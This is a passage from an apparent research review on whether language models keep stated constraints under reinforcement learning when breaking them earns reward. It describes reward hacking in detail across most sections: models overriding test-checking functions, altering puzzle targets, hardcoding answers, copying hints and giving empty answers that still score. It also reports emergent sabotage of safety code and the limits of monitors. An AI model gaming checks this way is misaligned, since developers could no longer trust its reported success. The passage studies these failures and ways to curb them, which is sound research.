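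Rollouts also share their early steps. Suppose the agent opens the test file in 10% of rollouts and edits it in 10% of those, which again gives a violation rate of 1%. Reading the tests is allowed and helps with many bugs, so in a typical compliant success the agent might open the file and leave it unchanged. Reinforcing that rollout makes the agent more likely to open the file and less likely to edit it once it is open. With one logit for each decision and ordinary gradient steps, the increase in opening has the larger effect at first, because an update changes a choice's logit more when that choice was less probable. If training reinforced only rollouts like this one, the violation rate would rise to about 4.8% before falling. By then, more than half of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a violating rollout, which could itself earn the reward.

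More precise credit assignment would not necessarily help. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes token-level rewards that add credit to steps that seem to raise the chance of success, so they would reinforce the edit itself, as an accurate critic would.

### From prompts without the constraint to prompts with it

Many training prompts do not mention the constraint, and on some of them the action it forbids is legitimate. For example, if a project's tests are out of date, the agent may have to edit them. Suppose training on such prompts raises the rate of test edits from 5% to about 50%, an increase of 3 in the log-odds. If half of that increase carries over to prompts that forbid editing the tests, the violation rate on those prompts rises from 1% to about 4%, even though no prompt in the batch included the ban.

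How much a learned violation carries over to prompts that forbid it depends on how strongly the ban changes the model's processing of the prompt, and the evidence is mixed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports on a model that learned to exploit the grader during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The model exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases under the system prompt used in training, which cast it as a programmer, and in 53.6% under a system prompt that explicitly forbade doing so. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), by contrast, cheating learned under a prompt that described the loophole almost disappeared once that description was removed, though this test withdrew a hint rather than adding a ban.

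### Hack bias and leakage

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a formula that covers both sampled violations and the indirect effects of shared weights. They study wrong answers that a verifier accepts, which they call hacks. The same algebra applies if "hack" means a success that violates the constraint and "correct response" means a success that complies with it. They assume a fixed verifier, a fixed set of prompts, and exact gradient flow, which is training with the exact gradient and infinitely small steps.

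Let G be the compliant successes, H the violating successes and N the failures, with total probabilities P_G, P_H and P_N. The log-odds of a violation among successes are z = log(P_H / P_G). For each group, s is the gradient of the log of its total probability, or equivalently the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over its responses. If g is the gradient of the average reward, then

dz/dt = (s_H − s_G) · g

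The difference s_H − s_G is the direction in weight space that raises violating successes fastest relative to compliant ones. Its inner product with g measures how far a step toward higher reward also goes in that direction. Since g itself depends on the three groups, Moya and colleagues can split the rate into two parts:

dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|²]

Here p is the success rate and q is the violating share of successes.

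They call the first term in the brackets correctness-to-hack leakage. The direction s_G − s_N favours compliant successes over failures, so the inner product measures whether learning to succeed compliantly also raises the share of successes that violate the constraint. The inner product can be positive or negative.

The second term, hack bias, is q times the inner product of s_H − s_G with itself. That inner product measures how differently the weights must change to favour the two kinds of success. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the same change favours both equally. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that exploiting a loophole and solving a task honestly produce distinct gradient patterns. If that is correct, the inner product is well above zero in real models.

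The violating share grows exactly when the sum in the brackets is positive, and the average reward then rises too. If violations are extremely rare, q is close to zero and only leakage remains. Violations can therefore become more common while nearly all the reward comes from compliant successes. The hack bias increases with their share, which favours further growth. Moya and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop but do not claim that it always continues to the end, because the gradients also change during training.

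The running example shows the effect of sharing parameters. With a separate logit for each of the four cells, leakage is always −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the violating share grows only if it already exceeds one half. Now suppose the policy has only two weights. One raises the logit of every success, and the other raises the logits of violations and lowers those of compliant responses by the same amount. The table gives leakage and hack bias at the start of training.

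| Prompt and weights | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, separate logits | −1 | 0.09 | −0.91 |
| Easy, two shared weights | −0.005 | 0.17 | +0.17 |
| Hard, separate logits | −1 | 1.80 | +0.80 |
| Hard, two shared weights | −0.004 | 3.60 | +3.60 |

The sizes depend on how the weights are defined, so only the signs can be compared between the two kinds of policy. The signs differ on the easy prompt, where most failures come from rollouts that complied. With a shared weight, lowering the probability of those failures also lowers the probability of compliant successes, whereas with separate logits, compliant successes still benefit from being more common than noncompliant ones.

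### Simulations with different starting shares

Moya and colleagues checked the formula in contextual bandits, one-step problems where the policy receives a prompt, picks a response and gets a reward. Each of the eight prompts had 16 compliant successes, 16 violating successes and 16 failures, and the policy used the same four weights for all prompts. Two thirds of responses succeeded at the start. Leakage began at −1 and hack bias at 4q, so a violating share above 25% should grow at first.

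| Initial violating share | Initial hack bias plus leakage | Probability of a compliant success during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | Rises |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | Falls |

The success rate rose in all three cases, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen improvement throughout. With an initial share of 0.3, compliant successes became more common at first because the overall growth in successes outweighed the shift toward violations. As hack bias grew and leakage stayed near −1, the shift eventually outweighed the growth, and compliant successes became less common.

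In another test, Moya and colleagues kept the initial share at 0.3 and changed only the failures. When the failures resembled violating successes, leakage was −3 and compliant successes kept increasing. When the failures resembled compliant successes even more closely than in the original setup, leakage was +1 and compliant successes rose briefly, then began to decline. The second case is relevant to hard tasks, where nearly all failures are honest attempts.

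A small neural network that learned its own features produced the same three patterns as the table. Both simulations used exact gradients and responses whose features the experimenters had arranged in advance, so they confirm the mechanism but don't show how strong it is in a language model. The next section covers Moya and colleagues' language-model experiment. Practical training also uses sampled groups, clipping and optimizers such as Adam, each of which can change the dynamics. In the bandits, ordinary finite steps stayed within about 0.01 of the exact flow, but Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment shows that larger steps can reverse the direction of the change.

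### What the reward record cannot show

Moya and colleagues also ask whether one can tell from the training data which successes are violations. They consider a record of every prompt, rollout and reward, together with the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients, but with no information about correctness beyond the rewards.

Suppose every success is legitimate in one case, but some of the same successes are violations in another. The rewards are identical, so the algorithm samples the same rollouts, makes the same updates and leaves the same record. A monitor that uses only this record will raise the alarm equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

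Knowing that some successes are violations does not help a monitor tell which ones. If a labelling of the successes includes both violations and compliant successes, swapping the two labels again leaves the record unchanged. A monitor's conclusion about any particular success will therefore be wrong at least half the time under one of the two labellings.

The swap also means that no correction using only the record can be guaranteed to work under both labellings. If a method adjusts the updates to make violating successes less likely without making compliant ones less likely, the same adjustment makes compliant successes less likely when the labels are swapped. Such a method may still happen to work on a particular task.

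Regularisation is one such method, because a penalty depends only on the policy, the reference and the reward. Moya and colleagues do derive a limit on how far violations can spread under a KL penalty. If training starts from the reference policy, the divergence cannot exceed (1 − p)/β, where p is the initial success rate, and the probability of a violating success can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. On the hard prompt with β = 0.04, this limit is 3.5, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1. Guaranteeing a change of at most 5 percentage points would require a β of about 198.

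A penalty that pulls the policy back toward the reference also makes violations more common if training has made them rarer than they were under the reference. Li and colleagues observed this when each prompt had a different accepted wrong answer. Ordinary training nearly eliminated those answers and reached 98% accuracy, but training with a penalty of β = 0.3 kept them at their original share and ended at 82% accuracy.

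These limits need fewer assumptions than the growth formula. The arguments about detection and identification do not require gradient flow, so they also apply to sampled updates. The result about corrections is stated for continuous training, but the correction can be any function of the record. All the limits assume a fixed verifier. If developers add tests after discovering a violation, the new rewards carry information the old ones lacked.

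Moya and colleagues also assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. They need this to show that when the success rate holds steady, any probability that hacks lose goes to correct answers. The growth formula holds without this assumption if G contains only the correct answers that the verifier accepts. The limits also hold without it, because allowing such rejections only adds possible labellings. For an unrewarded constraint, the assumption always holds, because a compliant success earns the reward by definition.

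### When the constraint can be checked

The proofs allow any labelling of which successes are violations. But when a constraint is stated, such as "do not edit the tests", the developer knows what counts as a violation. A program can compare the test files before and after each rollout and label every success correctly. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can exclude the labellings their proofs depend on. They propose correcting the updates with labels from audits of some of the successes.

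The gradient-fingerprint method also relies on outside information. It groups responses by their gradients, and someone then has to inspect a few samples from each group to decide which groups are exploiting a loophole.

The limits matter more for constraints that no simple program can check, such as an unwritten expectation that an agent will avoid needless changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) predicts that learned reward models and monitors of a model's reasoning will catch some of the dishonestly obtained answers that a verifier accepts.

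Even when a program can check a constraint, training still needs a reward for the task itself. *LIFT* (2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions, describes a run in which the reward depended only on whether a response met the constraints in its prompt. Over 390 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, the median response length fell from 114 words to 18. By the end, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1, because the reward did not depend on whether they answered the question.

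## Training experiments in which breaking the requirement pays

Several groups have trained language models on tasks where breaking a requirement makes the reward easier to earn. The requirements range from ignoring a user's wrong guess to leaving a test file alone. Most of the prompts do not forbid the violation, so these runs test whether a habit survives, which is a weaker test than checking whether a model keeps obeying an instruction. In two *Countdown-Code* runs, the prompt does forbid it. These runs come last because they make sense only in comparison with the other runs in that environment.

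### Hints that are right often enough

According to the covariance rule, the direction of drift depends on whether rollouts that violate the requirement get more reward than those that comply. Soubki and colleagues varied which kind got more reward while keeping the reward function the same. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic problems such as (36 + 22) × 6, each with four options. The prompt also contained a user's guess, such as "My guess is B." A correct answer received a reward of 1 and any other answer 0, regardless of the guess. The requirement was that a wrong guess should not change the model's answer, though no prompt told the model to ignore guesses.

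In five conditions, the guess was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a sixth condition had no guesses. Each run had 100 updates on 16 new questions, with eight responses per question and no clipping or KL penalty. Soubki and colleagues ran every condition three times.

To measure how much a user's wrong guess influenced the model, the researchers gave it 512 fixed questions in two versions, each suggesting a different wrong option. The score is the fraction of questions on which the model chose the first wrong option when the user suggested it, minus the fraction on which it chose that same option when the user suggested the other one. A model that ignores guesses scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

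Models trained with guesses that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong guess. In the other three conditions, wrong guesses had almost no effect at the end of training.

The covariance rule predicts roughly this threshold. With four options, copying a guess that is right 25% of the time earns no more reward than choosing at random. Copying a guess that is right half the time earns more than answering independently if the model gets fewer than half the questions right by itself. Accuracy that low is plausible for such a small model, especially since the 16-token limit on responses left little room to work out an answer.

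Copying the guess earns a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. If each prompt had its own probabilities, training would encourage copying on some questions and discourage it on others. But all prompts share the same parameters, every question was new, and the prompt gave no sign of whether the guess was right. The model could therefore only learn to copy more or less often in general, depending on how often copying was rewarded across all questions.

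Copying a user's guess that is right 90% of the time is sensible and does harm only when the guesses get worse. Copying is more worrying in the 50% condition, where the user is wrong half the time.

The Price equation accounted closely for these changes. Soubki and colleagues estimated its covariance term from sampled responses at each update. The sum of these estimates over 100 updates, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.033 of the directly measured change in every condition.

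### When the network's own representation changes

In the test on internal features described in the theory section, Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers after the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero. They also ran a version with all layers trainable, so a feature could become more or less active on the same response. The sum of selection and transmission still correlated with the measured changes at 0.999. Without the first measured interval, which contained the largest changes, the correlation was 0.90.

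The average size of transmission was 55% of the average measured change among the five features initially associated with correct answers, but only 2% among the five associated with wrong answers.

For one feature, the two terms had opposite signs. Training made responses that scored high on this feature more common, which raised its average by about 0.10 over the first three updates. At the same time, the network changed so that the same responses scored about 0.15 lower, so the average fell even though selection favoured the feature. Both signs also held in fresh samples in all three runs.

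A developer who tracked compliance through an internal feature could be misled in the same way, because the feature's activation might weaken while responses in which it is active become more common. Counting rollouts that edit the test file avoids this problem.

### A copied answer that passes the check

Moya and colleagues tested their analysis of hack bias and leakage on a language model with a digit-replacement task. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digit 1 with one pair of digits and the digit 2 with another, followed by six digits to convert. The model has to write out each replacement and then the 12-digit answer, but the verifier checks only the answer's last two digits. The prompt also includes a hint in which those two digits are right but the first ten are not, so copying the hint earns the reward for a wrong answer.

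Before reinforcement learning, Moya and colleagues trained the model, Qwen2-0.5B, on correct solutions, copied hints, and correct answers with the last digit changed, which the verifier rejects. The model therefore did not discover copying by itself. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, each with eight responses to each of two prompts. The table gives the results on test prompts, averaged over five runs for each kind of training, and includes three versions with audits, explained below.

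| Training | Accepted by the verifier | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

With ordinary GRPO, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56% to 98%. Copying earned more reward because copied answers always passed, whereas earlier training had taught the model to get the last digit wrong in some of its own answers.

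The higher success rate of copying is not enough to explain the collapse in correct answers. Under the exact natural gradient, correct and copied answers would have kept their ratio on each prompt. If every prompt had started from the averages in the table, about 44% of answers would have ended up correct, more than at the start. But ordinary gradients favour the more probable of two equally rewarded responses, and copying was the more common kind of success. Copying was also the same action on every prompt, so reinforcing it on one prompt could make it more likely on all of them. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

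When Moya and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different mix of examples in the earlier training, correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. In both runs, more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before reinforcement learning began, so neither tests whether a rare violation would spread.

An audit shows whether an accepted answer is fully correct. The algorithm uses the audited answers to estimate which weight change would make accepted wrong answers more likely. It removes the part of that change that would also alter the acceptance rate, then moves the weights in the direction opposite to the remainder after the usual GRPO step.

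Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all, and correctness still reached 95.2%. Auditing half gave slightly lower correctness, but the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. Leaving out the removal step slowed progress but gave similar final results. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 65.6% without that step and 85.0% with it.

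This correction was strong, at least as large as the GRPO step it followed, and the audits were always accurate. Partial auditing would be most useful for requirements that only a person can judge, but people would make errors, which this experiment did not include.

### Tampering with the tests

*Countdown-Code* is the closest experiment to the running example. The model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, using each of several given numbers exactly once. For example, it might have to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It receives two Python files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the solution, and the other contains a function that checks the solution. The model returns both files. The main part of the reward is 1 if the returned check passes and 0 if it fails, and a smaller part depends on format.

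The model can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the checking function to accept anything. The experimenters also test each solution against the original puzzle, but don't use the result in training. They count a response as cheating if it passes the returned check without solving the original puzzle.

The standard prompt gives the rules of the puzzle but does not forbid editing the test file. It asks for edited versions of both files and tells the model it will earn the reward only if the test passes and the format is right. The unrewarded requirement is to solve the puzzle in the prompt.

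The experimenters first used GRPO to train eight openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six improved at the puzzles, although they had the same loophole.

Limited exploration probably explains much of this difference. With 4,000 puzzles, five passes and eight rollouts per puzzle in each pass, a run contains about 160,000 rollouts, so a form of cheating with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout would most likely never appear. In the two models that did learn to cheat, cheating rose sharply as their success on the real puzzles levelled off. On the puzzles they still could not solve, a cheating rollout would often have been the only success in its group, as on the hard prompt.

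Whenever the 3B model cheated, it changed the target and left the test file unedited. On the puzzle above, it tried several sums, found that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 makes 175, and replaced 57 with 175 in the file. It cheated on about 60% of puzzles, and a monitor that looked only for edited tests would have missed every case.

### About 190 examples among 15,600

Developers often train a model on worked solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally tampered with the check when it could not find an answer. As is common, the data was filtered by keeping every solution that passed the check. Of the 15,599 that remained, 190 (about 1.2%) had passed by cheating.

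After five passes through this data, the models still almost never cheated. Several of them then learned to cheat within 100 updates of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated without the worked solutions, reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose the most likely token, and on 85.0% when it sampled normally. Almost all of this cheating consisted of overriding the checking function.

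As cheating spread in these two models, they solved fewer puzzles honestly, so cheating displaced solutions they had been able to find. As in the digit task, the ratio between two kinds of success changed even though both earned the same reward. The same edit overrides the checking function in every puzzle, but the correct sum differs from puzzle to puzzle.

A control run shows that the cheating examples caused the cheating. The experimenters removed them from the worked solutions and otherwise trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same way. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and by the end the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other condition. The loophole would have earned just as much reward in this run, but the model almost never used it, so training had little cheating to reinforce.

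The same contaminated data did not affect every model this way. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at any point, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. *Countdown-Code* suggests that differences in the models' earlier training may explain this, but does not test the idea. The experimenters updated all the weights of the 3B and 4B models but only a small set of added weights in the 7B and 8B ones, so comparing models by size also means comparing training methods. The difference in method does not explain the result for Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained the same way as the 7B and 8B models that did cheat.

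To test the effect of the number of cheating examples, the experimenters built sets of 2,000 worked solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating, and used them on three small models. The table gives the approximate cheating rate each model reached.

| Cheating examples | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 80%, after a slower start | 19% | 40% |
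| 200 or 400 of 2,000 (10% or 20%) | 80% | 45–52% | 45–52% |

*Countdown-Code* concludes that the proportion of cheating examples matters, rather than their number. But the sets in these runs were all the same size, so the number rose with the proportion, and their effects can't be separated. The earlier runs allow a better comparison. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after seeing about 190 cheating examples among 15,599, but reached about 80% after seeing 100 among 2,000. This suggests that proportion matters more than number, though the larger set also contained eight times as many honest solutions.

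Those honest solutions may have reduced cheating on their own. Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat on about 60% of puzzles without any worked solutions, but on only 19% after training on a set of worked solutions in which 5% were cheating. A model that has practised honest solutions succeeds more often without cheating, so it gains less by cheating.

The habit also carried over to ordinary programming problems. The experimenters gave the models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks, with some tests visible and others hidden. An AI monitor looked for solutions that just returned the answers to the visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that did this rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after both stages of training, and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after training on the worked solutions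 and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning.

On harder problems from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises, the cheating rates after training were between 10% and 14%. These rates are less certain than those for the puzzles, because the monitor's verdicts agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human annotators. The models cheated on these problems by writing answers into the code, although the puzzles had taught them to override a checking function, so what carried over was more general than a particular edit.

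### When the reward checks the constraints and ignores the task

The reward can also ignore the task itself. In the *LIFT* run described in the previous section, Qwen2.5-7B trained on data from IFTrain, a set of user requests with added constraints that a program can check. A response earned a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise, whether or not it answered the request.

Answering the prompt often makes the constraints harder to meet. One prompt required a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appears more than four times. A real chapter would almost certainly exceed that limit. By the end of training, the model's entire response was "China", which earned the full reward.

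The reward had reached its maximum by step 180, when the median response was 28.5 words long, but the median kept falling, to 18 words at step 390. Over the same period, the share of very short responses with high scores rose from 28.5% to 38%. A developer watching only the reward would have missed this second half of the decline.

For comparison, *LIFT* trained the same model on its own data, which asks for documents with specified sections. The reward for this data also depends on whether an AI judge finds the requested content in those sections. The median response length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no response was both very short and high-scoring. Because these prompts call for longer answers, *LIFT* also tried a version with shorter prompts in the style of IFTrain. That run did not collapse into very short, high-scoring responses either, although its topics still differed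 from IFTrain's.

The damage outside the training data was small. The IFTrain model's score on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with detailed expert-written criteria, fell from 0.392 to 0.374 by step 180. Its score on IFBench, whose constraints resemble those in training, rose from 0.270 to 0.430. The model may therefore have learned to give empty answers mainly on prompts that resembled its training data.

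### Making the violation pay less

The content judge lowers the reward for an empty answer. *Countdown-Code* tried a more direct penalty on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after the model had been trained on the contaminated worked solutions. Every cheating response that passed had 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 subtracted from its reward, so cheating still earned more than failing but less than solving the puzzle.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the effect of such a penalty varies between groups. Suppose one response in a group of eight cheats successfully and the other seven fail. Ignoring the format reward, the cheating response gets an advantage of +2.65 with any of the three penalties or with none. The penalty only has an effect if the group also contains an honest success. With one honest success and six failures, the advantage of cheating is +1.73 without a penalty, +1.38 with a penalty of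 0.25 and +0.28 with a penalty of 0.75. The advantage is negative when the reward for cheating is below the group's average.

A penalty should therefore work better as the model gets better at the task. All three penalties kept cheating below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The honest success rate recovered and kept rising. The run without cheating examples eventually solved 78% of the puzzles, so honest attempts can earn slightly more on average than the 0.75 that cheating earns under the mildest penalty. By the same calculation, penalties should work less well on tasks that the model can hardly ever solve honestly.

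Increasing the penalty also reduced cheating on tasks outside the training data, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. A developer can apply the penalty just by comparing the files to see which responses tampered with them.

The stricter verifier that Helff and colleagues used in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* gave no reward for listing the examples' labels instead of inferring the rule. Inferring the rule was part of the task, and once they had found a suitable test, a verifier could check for it, so the reward no longer ignored this requirement.

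### Runs in which the prompt forbids the violation

Unlike the experiments so far, two runs in *Countdown-Code* explicitly banned cheating in the training prompt while still rewarding it. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after it had been trained on the contaminated worked solutions. With the same reward and loophole but no ban, this model ended up cheating on 85% to 96% of puzzles.

The milder ban was an instruction not to modify the test file or its checking function, and to concentrate on filling in the blank with legitimate arithmetic. The stricter ban also prohibited any other trick, used capital letters for emphasis, and included a warning that an attempt would invalidate the solution. Despite this warning, training still rewarded successful tampering.

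The table compares these runs with training under the standard prompt. The last row shows a run with the opposite kind of addition, a note that explains the loophole.

| Addition to the training prompt | Cheating | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85–96% | Falls as cheating spreads |
| Milder ban | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Stricter ban | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
| Note explaining the loophole | Near 100% with the note, almost none without it | Falls early, then partly recovers |

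Both bans substantially limited cheating, even though cheating would have earned as much reward as before. This fits the earlier section's account of sampling. A model that follows the ban at the start of training produces fewer cheating rollouts for the algorithm to reinforce. The bans also worked faster than the penalties, which can only act on cheating that has already appeared.

The fall in honest success is harder to explain. Under the stricter ban, the model stopped solving puzzles and mostly did not cheat either, so most of its responses received no reward from the test. *Countdown-Code* reports this collapse but does not explain it. If all eight responses to a puzzle fail in the same way, every advantage is zero. This could explain why the model did not recover, but not why it declined.

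The collapse also makes the low rate of cheating more surprising. With no honest successes, any successful cheating would usually have been the only success in its group and received an advantage of +2.65, the largest GRPO can give in a group of this size. Yet cheating stayed below 20%. Either the ban made the model attempt it very rarely, or the collapse also left the model unable to produce working edits.

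The result doesn't show how well the model obeyed the ban. Cheating was close to zero before reinforcement learning, so a rate just under 20% would still mean that compliance had eroded considerably. The measure also counts only responses that passed the returned check without solving the puzzle. The model may therefore have broken the ban more often than the cheating rate implies, because the measure omits edits to the test file that failed or that accompanied a correct solution.

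Both runs used the same model, which had already seen examples of the forbidden behaviour. Nobody repeated them with the unmodified Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which learned to cheat on its own, or with a model that had seen only honest solutions. Either would be a cleaner test of whether a stated constraint survives when the reward favours breaking it.

The timing of the ban may also matter. In the experiment from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* described in the previous section, a model learned to exploit its grader under one prompt, then did so in 53.6% of cases when tested under a system prompt that forbade it. The ban appeared only in the test. In *Countdown-Code*, the ban was present from the first update, before cheating had become common. The experiments also used different models and tasks, but their results are consistent with a ban being better at keeping a violation rare than at stopping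 one that training has already reinforced.

### Permission instead of a ban

The note in the last row of the table is an example of inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it is allowed to misbehave, or how to do so, and remove that text afterwards. According to the note, overriding the checking function would make the test pass. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated almost every time with the note and hardly at all without it.

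This is a safeguard only if the note is absent from later prompts. Users of a coding agent might mention a similar loophole in passing, and the experiment did not test how closely a prompt has to resemble the note to bring the cheating back. The method also reduced honest success somewhat, while the penalties and the removal of cheating examples did not.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding environments that Anthropic uses in its own reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat in these environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code for safety research. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but most of the misbehaviour elsewhere disappeared.

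The reward for cheating was the same with and without permission. A plausible explanation is that permission changed what the rewarded rollouts had in common. When the prompt did not allow cheating, the rollouts were examples of a model doing something it should not do, so training could reinforce that general tendency along with the particular trick, which would not apply when the prompt allowed it.

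A ban could reduce the number of violations while making each successful one more harmful. When a rollout edits the tests against an explicit instruction and still earns the reward, training reinforces disobedience, which could weaken other instructions too. *Countdown-Code* cannot settle this because it did not test whether the models trained under a ban became less obedient to other instructions.

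## Training experiments in which the reward is indifferent to the requirement

Many requirements have no obvious bearing on the reward. A model learning to solve equations earns no extra reward for agreeing to write hate speech, and it can usually answer in lower case and still be correct. If compliant and violating rollouts succeed equally often, the covariance rule predicts no change in compliance on average. Any lasting change must then come from sampling noise, shared parameters or a bias in the algorithm. Experimental results differ on how much these matter.

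### Refusals after training on mathematics and code

Cho and colleagues took six models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, three of their own and three public releases, and compared each with the model it was trained from. They gave every model 1,418 harmful prompts from five benchmarks, on subjects such as hate speech and physical danger. One classifier scored the responses from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and a second, from the HarmBench project, labeled each response as harmful or not.

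The average score changed by −0.019 (95% confidence interval: −0.040 to 0.006). In two public models that had learned mathematics through supervised fine-tuning, it rose by 0.828. The share of harmful responses fell by about 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by about 25 after supervised fine-tuning.

The average for reinforcement learning combines increases and decreases that partly cancel out. The table breaks it down by model, weighting each benchmark by its number of prompts. This weighting reproduces both reported averages to within 0.001.

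| Starting model | Training | Score before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, mathematics (public release) | 1.70 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (public release) | 2.78 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (own run) | 2.78 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, code (public release) | 1.36 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics (own run) | 1.36 | +0.09 |
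| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics (own run) | 1.05 | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 1.05 | +0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 1.05 | +1.05 |

The model that was safest before training gave harmful responses more often afterward. Its rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7% on BeaverTails, the largest benchmark, with 1,000 prompts, and this increase is well beyond sampling error. The confidence interval for the average is narrow because there were many prompts. Treating the six models as the sample gives a range of roughly −0.17 to +0.13, so a moderate change in either direction is possible for the next model.

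Some of the other models started with few refusals. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful responses to 63% of the BeaverTails prompts. The whole fall in the harmful share on that benchmark came from the two models trained from it. The share rose in the other four models, by less than 3 points in three of them. The HarmBench classifier does not count vague or very short responses as harmful, so a lower share may mean that the answers were less usable, not that the model refused more often.

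The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also uneven. The two supervised models and one reinforcement-learning model all started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The supervised models became more harmful than the reinforcement-learning model, but their accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, also rose from 81.6% to over 91%, while the reinforcement-learning model reached 82.2%. A model that barely changes on its training task may also change little elsewhere. The two public releases trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics gained 14 and 17 points on MATH-500 without a higher average harmfulness score, but they started from weakly aligned models.

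The training data contained mathematics and code, so no rollout involved a harmful request. The experiment therefore measures how much training on one kind of prompt affects behavior on another, and does not test Cho and colleagues' theorem about safety and success being independent.

### Length and format constraints

Instructions about length and format seem to hold up less well. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three added constraints that a program can check. A prompt might ask for fewer than 500 words, forbid commas or require a certain closing sentence. The strict score counts a response only if it meets every constraint.

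The best of 23 publicly available reasoning models met all the constraints on 50.7% of the prompts. Compliance was highest on the easiest problems. In three models that Fu and colleagues examined more closely, compliance fell as the reasoning got longer. Harder problems take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain part of that decline.

Comparisons between released models cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size, data and earlier training. QwQ-32B, which was trained partly with reinforcement learning, met all constraints on 40% of the prompts, while s1-32B, which had only supervised training, did so on 21%, but other differences between the two models could explain some of the gap.

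Fu and colleagues also ran controlled experiments in which they trained four Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. In other runs they first fine-tuned the models on solutions from QwQ-32B, or added a small reward for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. The table converts their strict scores into numbers of prompts out of 420.

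| Starting model | Before | GRPO | GRPO with marker reward | Supervised | Supervised, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42 | 40 | 46 | 33 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 44 | 61 | 33 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39 | 35 | 32 | 33 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 36 |

GRPO alone lowered compliance in all four models, but only the drop in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied on 23 fewer prompts, is larger than chance would usually produce. Most of that loss disappeared with the marker reward. When GRPO followed supervised fine-tuning, it changed the number of compliant responses by at most three, so supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all the loss of compliance in those runs.

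Compliance started at only 9% to 16%, so these runs are a poor test of whether established compliance survives. Some of the initial compliance may have been accidental, since a short answer meets a word limit even if the limit had no effect on the model's output.

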